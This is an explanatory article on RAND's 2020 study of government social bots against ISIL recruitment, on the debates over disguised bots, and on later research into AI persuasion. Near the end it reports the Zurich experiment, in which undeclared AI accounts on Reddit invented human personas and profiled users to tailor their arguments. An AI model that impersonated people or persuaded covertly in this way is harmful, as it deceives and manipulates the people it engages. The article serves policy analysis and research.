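# William Marcellino and RAND's research on social bots against violent extremism

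## What the RAND study examined and recommended

William Marcellino is a senior behavioural scientist at RAND, an American nonprofit that researches policy, where he develops AI software for analysing text. He trained as a linguist, earned a doctorate in rhetoric at Carnegie Mellon University and served in the US Marines, according to Poynter's short biography *Bill Marcellino*.

In 2020, Marcellino and six RAND co-authors published a study of whether the US government could, and should, use social bots against violent extremist groups. A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. The simplest ones repost messages, while more elaborate ones answer people. Some disclose that they are bots. Others are sock puppets, accounts that pose as real people while someone else controls them. A person can also run a sock puppet by hand. The researchers mainly had in mind the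 Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant (ISIL), which was already using automated accounts to spread its propaganda.

*Counter-Radicalization Bot Research* (Marcellino, Magnuson and colleagues, 2020) starts from a problem of timing. ISIL recruiters looked for receptive people in open social media discussions, then moved the conversation to private channels, online or in person. This could happen quickly, and afterward anyone hoping to intervene lost sight of both the conversation and the person. The US government had staff writing messages against ISIL, but the team judged that it had no sophisticated way to get those messages to potential recruits in time. Software that watches many accounts at once and replies within seconds seemed a possible solution. The aim was counter-radicalization, which means keeping people from joining or supporting such groups, rather than catching or fighting those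 who already belong.

### How the team worked

The US State Department and the Pentagon's Combating Terrorism Technical Support Office sponsored the research. The team held 18 interviews with 22 experts, and the cited interviews date from October 2016 to March 2017. Ten of the experts came from industry, including platform staff and bot designers. The others were four academics, three legal scholars, three federal officials and two directors of an online programme against violent extremism. The list has no category for former extremists or people approached by recruiters, so the study's evidence about their reactions is second-hand.

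The team also reviewed the academic literature and the platforms' technical documentation, and in 2017 it wrote case studies of bots already in use. These ranged from medical chatbots that sort patients by urgency to the networks of fake accounts that backed Enrique Peña Nieto in Mexico. They also included a cautionary example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which trolls taught to post racist messages within a day of its release on Twitter in March 2016.

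The study was a policy assessment. The team did not build or test any bots, so its conclusions about which ones were promising were informed judgements based on interviews and other people's results. The research ended in August 2018 and then went through a security review. When the report was published in 2020, the technology it described was about three years old.

### What bots could do in 2017

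Marcellino and colleagues split a bot's work into three functions to judge what was technically possible. "Sense" covers finding and storing content, "decide" covers sorting it, and "act" covers posting or replying. A bot meant to reach someone drawn to ISIL would have to find that person's post, classify it as favourable to ISIL, and reply.

The team listed 22 capabilities and rated each as "mature" (well developed), "current" (good enough for some practical use, with significant improvement to come) or "further" (significantly farther off, but expected eventually). The five mature capabilities were capturing text, capturing images, capturing video and sound, classifying text at scale (for example, as for or against ISIL), and broadcasting posts. The team rated fourteen as current, including translation, mapping networks of accounts, following a scripted conversation and matching two people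 with each other. Only two, fluent conversation and the generation of audio or video, were rated as further, well beyond the technology of 2017. The last, fully automatic detection of other bots, fell between current and further because detectors and bot makers kept overtaking each other.

Bots of that period could find and sort pro-ISIL posts at scale, though they still missed things like sarcasm, especially outside English. They could not sustain an argument with the people who wrote the posts without being recognised as bots, which is much of the reason the team went on to favour designs that leave most of the talking to people.

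The 2020 study's rating for conversation has aged most, because large language models now converse fluently. Marcellino has since written about their possible uses. *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan, 2024) discusses how the Chinese military might use generative AI to manipulate social media in Taiwan. Any bot the 2020 study marked down because its software could not keep passing as human needs reassessing. Better software makes much less difference to the other problems the study counted against bots, which were legal exposure, broken platform rules and the damage from discovery.

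### The assessment method

The team used five criteria. The first was technical feasibility. The second was risk to ordinary social media users, such as loss of privacy, and the third was risk to whoever builds or deploys the bot, such as a lawsuit or scandal. The fourth was potential impact, which could mean reaching many people or affecting a few strongly. The fifth was complexity, meaning how many parties have to coordinate for the operation to work.

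It then broke a bot operation into eleven design variables:

- who deploys the bot, and for what audience
- on which platform it runs
- whether it broadcasts or addresses individuals, and whether it only posts or also converses
- what sets it off
- how much of the work is automatic, and how far it relies on AI as opposed to fixed rules
- how much data it keeps
- how much it posts
- whether it claims to be human
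- how openly it names its sponsor

The method treats human disguise and attribution separately, though they are easy to confuse. Human disguise is a bot's claim to be a person, while attribution is how openly the account is tied to the government behind it. For example, a bot can admit to being a bot and still hide who pays for it.

Team members scored the options for each variable on whichever criteria applied, using green for few limitations or concerns, yellow for considerable ones, and orange for serious ones that called for extreme caution. They chose each colour by consensus after reviewing the interviews, cases and literature. They used no formula or weights, so another team could reasonably have coloured some cells differently. The breakdown into variables is probably the useful part, because it turns the hard question of whether the government should use bots into smaller choices,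 with drawbacks that people can debate one at a time.

### The matchmaker example

Marcellino and colleagues applied the whole scheme to one design, a matchmaker bot that connects a person at risk of radicalization with human support, such as a counsellor or a former foreign fighter. Koko, an emotional-support service, had already used a similar bot, which passed a user's worry to another user, screened the reply and relayed it back.

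In the example, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) runs the bot. An NGO has more credibility with the audience than the US government does, and it faces less pressure to hand over what it learns about vulnerable people. However, the government gives up control and has to coordinate with a partner. One legal scholar told the team that "government cannot outsource what it cannot do," so using an NGO may not give the government much more legal freedom.

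The audience is adults outside the United States who are at risk of radicalization. Excluding Americans avoids much of the legal trouble over domestic propaganda and privacy, and the team thought minors were very risky to approach. But in 2017, software could not determine a user's age with certainty or perfectly separate Americans from everyone else, and researchers could not reliably predict who was at risk.

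The design avoids part of that difficulty by letting people select themselves. An advertisement on Facebook offers help, and anyone who wants it opens a conversation with the bot on a public messaging platform. Because the user starts the conversation, the privacy risk is small and the sponsor risks less embarrassment. This also fits the rules of Facebook and Telegram, which both restricted bots from messaging people uninvited. But someone still has to decide who sees the advertisement, and the bot can only help those who respond. People already warming to a recruiter may be among the least likely to respond. Too many responses would also be a problem. A platform representative who had directed at-risk users to partner organisations said the traffic overwhelmed those organisations.

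The conversation is one-to-one and runs in both directions. A director of an online intervention programme told the team that this work depends on getting to know a person and building trust, which broadcasting cannot do. But two-way conversation also lets a user prompt the bot to say something foolish and embarrass its owner by publishing a screenshot. Two further choices limit this risk. The first is a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which software handles routine exchanges and passes hard or urgent ones to a person. This gives the operator more control and precision but somewhat reduces scale. The second is to have the bot follow fixed rules and learn nothing from its users, so that trolls cannot corrupt it as they did Tay. One interviewee from industry said, "You don't want your counter-radicalization bots to become radicalized." However, a rule-bound bot will not improve with practice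 and will cope badly with the unexpected.

The bot keeps no data. This protects users and spares the NGO from liability for holding personal information about people who have shown an interest in extremism. It also means that the bot cannot recognize returning users and that its makers have no logs to help them improve it. The NGO would have little data for measuring results, which would make it harder to follow the team's advice to test bots gradually.

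Next, the bot discloses that it is a bot. This would make most persuasive bots less credible, but it does little harm to the matchmaker, which only makes an introduction before a human does the persuading. Disclosure also means the bot doesn't depend on a deception that would fail if discovered.

The final choice is two-click attribution, under which a reader must follow a link to learn who is behind the account. In the team's illustration, a profile says that the account belongs to a network countering violent extremism and links to a web page that acknowledges the US government's involvement in small print. This is meant to keep some credibility with people who distrust Washington while allowing the government to say, if asked, that nobody hid anything. It is the least comfortable part of the design, because the bot is open about being a machine but much less open about its sponsor, and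 its credibility with these readers lasts only until they follow the link.

The team did not specify the volume of activity. It considered every element feasible with the technology of the time, but named two-way conversation and separating Americans from foreigners as the harder parts.

### The rankings

The team used the same approach, without the complexity criterion, to compare twelve kinds of bot in three families. It presented its judgements as relative and warned that much depends on how a particular bot is built.

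| Family | Bot | What it does | The team's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Matchmaker | Connects people at risk with human support | Among the most feasible, with lower risk than many alternatives |
| | Prompter | Suggests replies to a human operator, who decides what to send | Lowest risk of all; impact limited by the number of operators |
| | Influence | Engages at-risk accounts one-to-one | Depends on the design; more impact tends to bring more risk |
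| | Dis/inform | Broadcasts favourable messages | Considerable risk of public backlash, limited impact |
| | Astroturf | Amplifies existing anti-extremist posts to suggest grassroots support | Possibly safer than broadcasting, still legally doubtful |
| Disruption | Exposer | Openly identifies other accounts as bots or trolls | The most practicable in this family |
| | Policeman | Flags extremist accounts for removal | Feasible, but adds little and raises free speech problems |
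| | Noise | Floods extremist hashtags with unrelated posts | Risks outweigh benefits |
| | Masquerade | Poses as a recruit to waste recruiters' time | Out of reach in 2017, with weak impact |
| | Zombie | Takes over an opponent's network of bots | Out of reach in 2017, with extreme risk |
| Intelligence collection | Harvest | Befriends extremists to gather private profile data | More feasible than the mousetrap, with extreme risk |
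| | Mousetrap | Poses as a supporter to enter closed extremist networks | Would need a human to take over after an invitation |

None of the three favoured bots has to pass for a person. The matchmaker and the exposer are openly presented as bots, and the public never interacts with the prompter. The prompter might give an operator three draft replies tailored to a target's interests and a particular forum's slang, and the operator picks one, edits it and sends it. The operator's choices then become training data for later versions. The low risk applies only to the software. If the operator writes from an account that hides its sponsor, the prompter does not reduce the risk of exposure.

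The team ranked the exposer highly but noted that ISIL's followers may not care whether a bot or a troll is feeding them information. Americans are more likely to care if a supposed fellow citizen is really a Russian troll. The exposer, the best of the disruption bots, therefore seems better suited to countering state-sponsored disinformation, which the team treated as a second application of its work, than to countering recruitment, the problem it began with.

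The targets of a noise bot can switch to a new hashtag. When pro-government bots in Mexico flooded the protest hashtag #YaMeCanse, its users added a number to the end and carried on, eventually going through 34 versions. A government that flooded hashtags would also break platform rules and drown out other people's speech, and would achieve at best a brief interruption.

### The recommendations

Marcellino and colleagues said their most important conclusion was that bots were technically feasible and could plausibly have an effect against groups like ISIL or foreign disinformation. They advised the government to invest where the potential return was relatively high and the risk relatively low. They ran no trial of their own, so "plausibly" is the right word, and most of their recommendations concern how to proceed without knowing whether the bots will work.

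The RAND study recommended that agencies jointly conduct a legal review of the principles all government bots must follow, and that each operation then get its own legal review. Programmes should focus on narrowly defined audiences abroad, should not select people by religion, and, where appropriate, should keep what they learn away from police and intelligence agencies. The government should also seek a platform's permission before deploying a bot there. The researchers acknowledged that some valuable and otherwise ethical operations would break a platform's terms of service, and they limited this recommendation to cases where asking is "necessary and possible."

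The RAND study favored starting with small tests. The government could support an NGO or a partner country, with the matchmaker bot as a prime candidate, or try a prompter bot internally, where a failure would be much less likely to become public. Whoever runs the trial should examine the setting as well as the software. Before Tay, Microsoft had released Xiaoice, a chatbot built on similar technology, on a private messaging service in China, and it had none of Tay's trouble.

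The study recommended that the government be open about its bots by default wherever they could still work, and publish a doctrine on how it intends to use them. This doesn't settle what to do when openness would stop a bot from working. Several experts told the team that a visible American sponsor would ruin a bot's credibility, and many said that a hidden one would eventually be discovered.

The authors accepted that the United States might have legitimate needs for disguised bots, but thought it should generally fund technology to detect them instead, because the world would probably be safer if extremists and hostile states struggled to deceive people with bots. Marcellino also worked on detection for the British Ministry of Defence. In *Human-machine detection of online-based malign information*, Marcellino, Cox and colleagues (2020) built a machine learning model and used it to distinguish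 Russian trolls from genuine political supporters in the online debate over the 2016 US election. They identified 775 troll accounts posing as supporters of Clinton or Trump, alongside 1.9 million authentic accounts, and proposed trying the model next on the Brexit debate.

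## Open bots, covert bots or no government bots

The experts the RAND team interviewed disagreed about how much a government bot should disclose. Some thought it should always say that it is a bot. Others thought that labeling the bots as American would make the effort worthless. The legal scholars worried that such bots would harm free speech however they were labeled. The RAND team mostly favored openness but allowed exceptions that are hard to reconcile with one another.

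### Openness by default

Marcellino and colleagues described a rough spectrum with four points, from least to most transparent: a bot can claim to be human, identify itself as a bot, identify itself as a US government bot, or identify itself as a US government bot with a specific goal. They suggested that the government determine how transparent each bot could be and still do its job. In the designs they liked best, people do the persuading, so there is little reason to disguise the bot.

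This spectrum is cruder than the team's own list of design variables, which treats whether a bot poses as a human separately from whether it names its sponsor. The spectrum has no place for an account that names the State Department as its sponsor but doesn't disclose whether a person or a program writes its posts.

The case for openness is partly moral. One interviewee from industry proposed as an ethical baseline "for bots to own up to the fact that they are bots." The team added that many Americans and foreigners expect the US government to be direct with them, and that bots posing as people could reduce trust in the internet as a whole. A government official told the team that "what we do online will be modeled by others," who may be less careful. The official also feared that the United States would look hypocritical when it criticised governments that interfere with free expression.

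A practical argument against covert bots probably carried more weight with Marcellino and his co-authors. Many of the interviewees expected hidden sponsors to be discovered eventually. If that happens, the disguise has only delayed the loss of credibility, and the sponsor is also accused of lying.

The phrase "could still do its job" is the weak point, because the agency running the bot defines the job. An agency that sets out to make someone believe a fellow Muslim disagrees with ISIL has already ruled out openness. Marcellino and his colleagues wanted the government to publish principles for its bots, but these would constrain little unless they limited the goals as well as the methods. Openness about the source also doesn't guarantee honest content. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, treats transparency of origin as only one of three criteria for an acceptable influence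 operation, alongside the quality of the content and the action the content calls for. One of its test cases is the American effort to sell the Iraq war, in which senior officials made false claims about Iraqi weapons under their own names.

### Covert work where a label would ruin it

An academic who had advised the government on ISIL's Twitter activity told the team that with this audience, "anything that's attributed to the U.S. is pointless." In the academic's view, a newcomer gets a hearing in a closed community by "adopting their language and point of view to a certain extent," which the United States cannot do under its own name. A director of an online programme against violent extremism asked why bots "have to be affiliated."

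Marcellino and his RAND colleagues accepted much of the premise behind the argument for secrecy. They judged that naming the US government as a message's source severely limits its credibility with almost every likely audience, including Muslim activists who already oppose ISIL. The argument for secrecy is therefore practical. Recruiters target people who listen only to insiders, and even an honest message can't protect those people if they dismiss it on sight.

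An industry expert who had worked at the Pentagon said that detection systems look largely for volume, so a small, focused operation that blends in with other activity is "much, much harder to detect." That seems plausible, but such an operation gives up much of the scale that made bots attractive.

The interviews also support covert bots less firmly than the best-known quotations suggest. A government expert told the team that even a perfect message "loses all credibility" if it comes out that an American botnet is pushing it. The same expert warned that bots get discovered in the long run. Together, these statements count against covert bots at least as much as against labelled ones. The programme director was questioning affiliation, not whether bots should pretend to be human, and said in the same interview that bots would have to team up with people. The ISIL specialist, an academic,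 is the clearest advocate of disguise and suggested using cheap bots to win invitations to private ISIL channels, then alerting a human officer as soon as one succeeded. The approach could work even if most attempts failed, as they do in email scams.

Justin Malzac defends influence operations in general on legal grounds. Malzac (2022) complains that scholars concentrate on what governments should not do, when there is "plenty of space" for lawful American operations. This argument doesn't establish that any particular disguised bot would be lawful, much less that it would work.

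CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and other parts of the military, was more enthusiastic than RAND. In *Social Media Bots*, McBride, Gold and Stricklin (2020) examined what bots could do for American special operations forces and concluded that their benefits could outweigh their risks. They sorted bot activity into six kinds: distributing content, amplifying it, distorting the balance of a conversation, hijacking a conversation, flooding it, and fracturing it into smaller ones. Their examples of distributing and amplifying are open. Troops help an embassy share news of a natural disaster or a public health campaign. The examples of distorting, flooding and fracturing are covert, and hijacking could be either. In the distorting example, special operations forces post inflammatory material in a foreign-language campaign to increase discord.

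The two studies reach different verdicts on flooding, and I think both can be right.

RAND's noise bot is meant to suppress extremist talk, so a brief interruption achieves little. McBride and colleagues, by contrast, had in mind someone live-tweeting a raid in progress. If irrelevant posts bury the troops' location for an hour or two, they have served their purpose. The CNA paper's claim that bots reduce the need for cultural expertise is harder to accept, because predicting the effects of inflammatory material takes a great deal of it, even if flooding a hashtag may not.

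McBride and colleagues at CNA expected governments and platforms to restrict automation, and suggested that special operations forces might seek authority for helpful or defensive bots before that happened. Marcellino and colleagues at RAND wanted agencies to ask the platforms' permission. The CNA team conceded that "US bots" could come to look as malicious as "Russian bots." Their optimism is based on literature and expert discussions. Some of their historical examples were almost certainly the work of people, but they included them because bots could have done the same.

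### Profiling and chilled speech

The legal scholars' objection applies before a bot posts anything, because someone must first decide who is at risk of radicalization. One scholar told the RAND team that the traits of people who commit terrorism "can't be generalized in a way that's scientifically valid," and could not see how to build a smart bot "without profiling people."

Two other interviewees thought software could identify people at risk, though they may have had an easier task in mind, such as sorting pro-ISIL posts from others. Nobody had a valid way to predict which of the people posting would turn violent, and this is very hard to predict because violence is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 people in a population of a million will commit an attack, and a program flags 90 of them and 1 percent of everyone else. That 1 percent is about 10,000 harmless people, so more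 than 99 percent of the program's warnings would be false.

An entry in an intelligence file could do a harmless person much more damage than an unwanted advertisement for a counselling service. The scholars likewise saw no major problem in "the mere annoyance of receiving posts," but worried about bots that alert the authorities or damage someone's reputation or credit score.

People may also stop speaking freely if they think the government is watching, even if no bot contacts them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already made that argument about government monitoring of social media. The RAND team cited ACLU statements about surveillance and pressure on platforms rather than conversational bots, so the ACLU's objections apply most to bots that collect intelligence or flag accounts.

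Handing the work to an NGO doesn't remove the objection, because the legal limits still apply to the government in a partnership. The RAND report leaves open how much support the government can give a partner before it is in effect contracting out its own actions.

Their main reply to the profiling problem is to let users make the first contact, as the matchmaker does. A platform that redirected certain searches to human-staffed resources told the team that feedback so far was "exclusively positive." Another interviewee described a survey in which people helped by a bot liked the platform more afterward. Both reports come from the industry, and people who felt watched may not have given feedback.

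Letting users start the conversation reduces the need to guess who they are. Someone who searches for an ISIL slogan could be a sympathiser, a journalist or a worried parent, and the platform can show all of them the same offer of help. But their consent is incomplete if the sponsor is hard to find. A user who opens a chat with what looks like an NGO has not knowingly agreed to talk to a programme funded by the US government.

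### Legal limits

The RAND team gave a policy overview of the law, not a legal review. The problems are easiest to see in examples of particular bots.

A government bot could report ISIL beheading videos to platforms, which often forbid such videos and let any user report them. But the First Amendment may protect circulating the videos as political speech, and a report from the government can carry an implied threat. Britain and the European Union both set up official units to refer extremist material to platforms. The United States considered doing the same, but it would have to avoid anything that amounted to coercing a company into removing protected speech.

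The First Amendment also bars the government from favouring one religion over another. A bot might look for forums used by a religious group that seems vulnerable to radicalization, then offer members material from moderate sects. If Americans are in the forum, the government is arguably promoting one version of a religion to its own citizens. Marcellino and his colleagues recommended selecting people by behaviour, politics or culture instead, which helps only if those criteria don't select the same believers.

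The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 lets the State Department and the government's foreign broadcasters address audiences abroad, but restricts their efforts to influence opinion at home. Since a 2012 amendment, they can make material made for foreign audiences available to Americans, but they still can't create content for a domestic audience. So an Arabic post about displaced Iraqis returning home may be lawful even if some Americans read it. It is harder to keep a bot that argues with individuals within the law, because its operators need to know where each person lives.

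Bots that pose as ISIL supporters could entrap people. If such a bot suggests an attack to someone who had no inclination to commit one, and then encourages it, the government may have induced the crime. One interviewee was more worried about the FBI running a bot than about a health agency doing so, partly for this reason.

Marcellino and colleagues asked whether the law against material support for terrorists might prohibit a bot that urges ISIL members to defect, and what would follow if a member became more radical and committed an attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the law could cover help meant to steer two designated groups towards resolving their conflicts peacefully, because such help was a service that could lend them legitimacy. The risk seems modest for bots, since persuading people to leave ISIL is hard to describe as a service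 to ISIL, but the team thought it real enough to suggest approaching people who had not yet joined. That approach makes the profiling problem worse, because software can identify confirmed ISIL accounts more easily than people who might someday join. Interviewees also expected less public anger over bots aimed at members.

Some of the rules have changed since the team finished its research in 2018. In the defence authorization act for 2020, Congress affirmed that the Secretary of Defense may conduct clandestine operations in the information environment, which strengthened the legal footing for covert military work abroad. The team had cited the mandate of the State Department's Global Engagement Center as one basis for countering extremist messages, but that mandate expired in December 2024 and the center closed. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not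 coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a challenge to federal contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so the ruling did little to clarify when a request becomes coercion.

Laws requiring bots to disclose themselves have so far mostly not covered bots used against extremism. California's law, in force since July 2019, applies to bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote, and a counter-radicalization bot normally does neither. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broader. It generally requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An NGO's matchmaker bot in Europe would probably have to disclose itself, as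 RAND's design already does, while a covert Pentagon bot probably would not.

### The RAND study's inconsistency on disguise

The RAND report gives three different answers on whether the government may disguise a bot as a person. The legal chapter says the government "cannot" use bots with false human identities. The summary says only that such disguises tend to heighten legal and ethical concerns. The recommendations accept that the United States might legitimately need disguised bots in some cases.

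Marcellino and his coauthors reasoned that the government may not use a bot to do what it could not lawfully do without one. That doesn't justify the strict version of their position, which rules out all disguised bots, because undercover agents routinely use false identities themselves. The milder wording in the summary is probably closer to what they can defend.

Their practical advice adds to the confusion because they urged honesty but also recommended carefully crafted profiles, since "in-group avatars with high follower counts" attract more positive engagement. A bot with an invented background could not follow both pieces of advice, though an organisation actually run by members of a community could.

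### A disguised bot under the 2023 ethics framework

Marcellino returned to these questions three years later in *Planning Ethical Influence Operations* (Paul, Marcellino and colleagues, 2023), which sets out a framework for the US military. The report starts from the fact that the Defense Department had no formal way to consider the ethics of influence apart from legal review. RAND describes the framework as using principles of necessity, effectiveness and proportionality. Planners screen a proposed operation, carry out a full ethical risk assessment, and then write a statement justifying it.

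The online dictionary Multitran quotes five tests for influence efforts from RAND's website. An effort should seek a legitimate outcome and be necessary to achieve it. Its means should harm nobody, or only people who are liable to harm. It should be highly likely to succeed, and it should have no unintended second-order effects. An effort that fails some of these tests may still be justifiable if its expected benefit "substantially outweighs the likely harm."

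Suppose the military runs a bot that poses as a young man in an Iraqi town. It finds people nearby who have shared ISIL videos and tells them, truthfully, that many recruits regret joining. Skerker (2023), a co-author of the framework, discusses a similar case in *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations*, in which a military team thousands of miles away writes a wave of social media posts against insurgents that seem to come from local people.

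The bot's goal of reducing recruitment is legitimate. Its necessity is doubtful until someone shows that real local critics or an openly labelled service could not do the same job. The test about harm is the hardest to pass. Skerker argues that people can lose their claim to honest dealing by violating others' rights or plotting to, and that people in adversarial roles such as spying waive it. An ISIL recruiter has plausibly lost or waived that claim, but a curious teenager who shared a video has not. Keeping the bot's content truthful would not solve this problem, because Skerker also counts a false source as deception. He considers it presumptively immoral to deceive people who have done nothing to forfeit their rights, so the operator would have to justify any exception.

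No one has shown that a bot like this has a high likelihood of success. It could also have second-order effects: ISIL might punish real townspeople it suspects of writing the posts, and exposing the bot could make every genuine local critic look like an American invention. Skerker worries that militaries will never officially record such effects, which would make it impossible to hold anyone accountable for them.

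On current evidence, the five tests alone would rule out the bot. The exception could still allow it, which is a problem because the people estimating the benefit may be the ones who want to run the operation. Under the framework, deceiving active ISIL members is easier to justify morally, but approaching people who have not joined carries less risk under the law on material support.

Part of the dispute over government bots is about values, and experiments can't settle it. Someone who objects to the government profiling suspected sympathisers will still object if the bots work. But much of the rest depends on facts that neither RAND nor CNA measured. If bots rarely change anyone's mind, they offer little benefit to justify their risks. If people listen to a declared bot about as readily as to a disguised one, there is much less reason to disguise bots as people, though whether to disclose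 Washington's involvement is a separate question. RAND's caution makes sense only if exposure does as much damage as its interviewees expected.

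## Whether bots can persuade, and whether disguise helps

### What the RAND team had to go on

The best experiment available to the RAND team concerned racist abuse on Twitter. Kevin Munger, then a doctoral candidate at New York University, had bots reply to 242 white men who had used a slur for Black people to harass someone. Each reply reminded the man that his words hurt real people. The bots had generic male avatars with light or dark skin, and either more than 500 followers, which Munger had bought, or fewer than ten. As Marcellino and colleagues recount, only the bots that both looked white and had many followers significantly reduced the men's use of the slur, and the reduction lasted one month. Bots that looked Black and had few followers led to more slurs from men whose accounts gave some identifying information.

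Munger counted slurs instead of asking for opinions, so his experiment is evidence of a change in online behaviour. The bot's apparent identity clearly mattered. But every bot posed as a person, and only three men accused one of being a bot, so the experiment can't show whether an openly labelled bot would have done worse.

In 2014, Chad Edwards and his co-authors compared an openly labelled bot with a person. They showed 240 undergraduates a mock Twitter page for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Half saw ten tweets from "CDC Scientist" and half saw the same ten from "CDC Bot", and the two groups' ratings of credibility did not differ significantly. A sample of that size could easily miss a modest difference. Both versions also carried the name of an agency that most of the students probably had no reason to distrust, so the result may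 not apply to an ISIL sympathiser looking at a State Department bot.

Some of the support for the matchmaker came from aNobii, a site for book lovers, where a bot suggested that users add a particular stranger to their contacts. Of the 361 users who made a new connection in the next 36 hours, 52 percent followed the suggestion. That figure excludes users who made no new connections, so the bot's success rate among everyone it contacted was presumably lower. In its own satisfaction figures, the emotional-support service Koko reported that 99 percent of people who posted a problem got a reply and that users rated 90 percent of the replies as helpful.

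Marcellino and colleagues also collected examples of bots failing. A bot that corrected Twitter users who called Caitlyn Jenner "he" got a lot of press, but its creator said it had changed very few minds. In Mexico, 23 of the 34 numbered versions of #YaMeCanse reached Twitter's trending list despite spam from bots. Spam was more effective against #RompeElMiedo, which protesters used to warn each other about the police. Bots began filling that hashtag with junk within 20 minutes of a map of a heavily policed area circulating there, and people on the street stopped getting the warnings. This supports CNA's view that flooding can bury urgent information, even if it does little against recruitment talk.

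### Fluent bots against expert persuaders

Bots can now hold the fluent conversations that the RAND team thought well out of reach in 2017, and conversation persuades better than broadcasting. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41 percent more than a single message written by the model did. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent.

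Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI against skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than 19 professional canvassers did.

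When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In another of their experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, more than three times as much as canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity did. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they donated.

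A change of opinion is also a poor guide to what someone will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on opinion and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information, which are good at changing opinions, are less good at getting people to act.

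The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. The more claims a persuader made, the more opinion moved. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so a government that wants its bots to be truthful can't rely on the audience to catch errors. Instructing the bots to be accurate may not be enough. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes election experiments in three countries in which models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right, despite explicit instructions to stick to the truth. Commentators on the research suspected gaps in the models' knowledge. Those gaps could plausibly be larger for a model arguing about local politics in an Iraqi town.

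### What a disguise adds

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so their results can't show what effect a label has. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot about one of 60 policies. Opinion moved by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the notice together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, and opinion in that group moved by only 6.3 points.

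The first comparison supports only a narrow conclusion, because 98 or 99 percent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The experiment shows that labelling an obvious chatbot reduces its persuasiveness little, if at all. That is reassuring for a design like the matchmaker, but it doesn't settle how well a convincing fake person would do.

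Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *PNAS Nexus*) came closer to settling whether disguise helps. They had a language model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief, and introduced it to some as an AI and to others as a human expert. The conversations reduced belief by similar amounts in both groups, a result Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite as consistent with their own. Posing as an expert differs from posing as a fellow Muslim from the same town, but this is still the most direct evidence on human disguise, and it suggests that disguise adds little once a conversation is under way.

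Passing as human may make a bot less persuasive. In the contest with the debaters, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. No person can write that fast, so an undercover bot would have to slow down and write less. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI do both, participants rated it as more human-like, but its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it only tied with debaters who had returned for extra coaching. A bot that argues as well as a champion debater and can hold thousands of conversations is still formidable, even if it no longer has much of an edge over skilled people in any single conversation.

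Participants in these experiments had already agreed to talk and were paid to listen, whereas RAND's interviewees argued for disguise largely as a way to get a hearing in the first place. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. Disguise could plausibly help a great deal in getting people to receive a message but hardly at all in getting them to accept it.

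There is some evidence for the first half of that. Researchers at the University of British Columbia ran 102 fake Facebook accounts in 2011, and people accepted more friend requests from accounts that looked like insiders. According to Marcellino and colleagues, people accepted only 20 percent of requests from accounts with no friends in common, almost half with one, and 80 percent with more than ten. Being open about an intention to persuade can also put people off. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in both the United States and Britain saw persuasive outreach as a greater threat to their freedom, and the British participants were less willing to take part in it. The drop in the United States was not statistically significant.

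A bot may therefore be more persuasive if it hides its purpose than if it hides that it is a bot. But an undercover account probably has to spend much of its time on ordinary chat to stay believable, which leaves less time to argue.

None of these experiments tests the interviewees' most emphatic claim, that an American government label makes a message worthless to people drawn to ISIL. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told all participants that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, they judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A government caught hiding its purpose might provoke at least as much resentment.

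### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested undeclared AI accounts on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Some accounts invented personal histories, including those of a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, a second model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts so that the model writing the reply could tailor its argument. A draft paper reported that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

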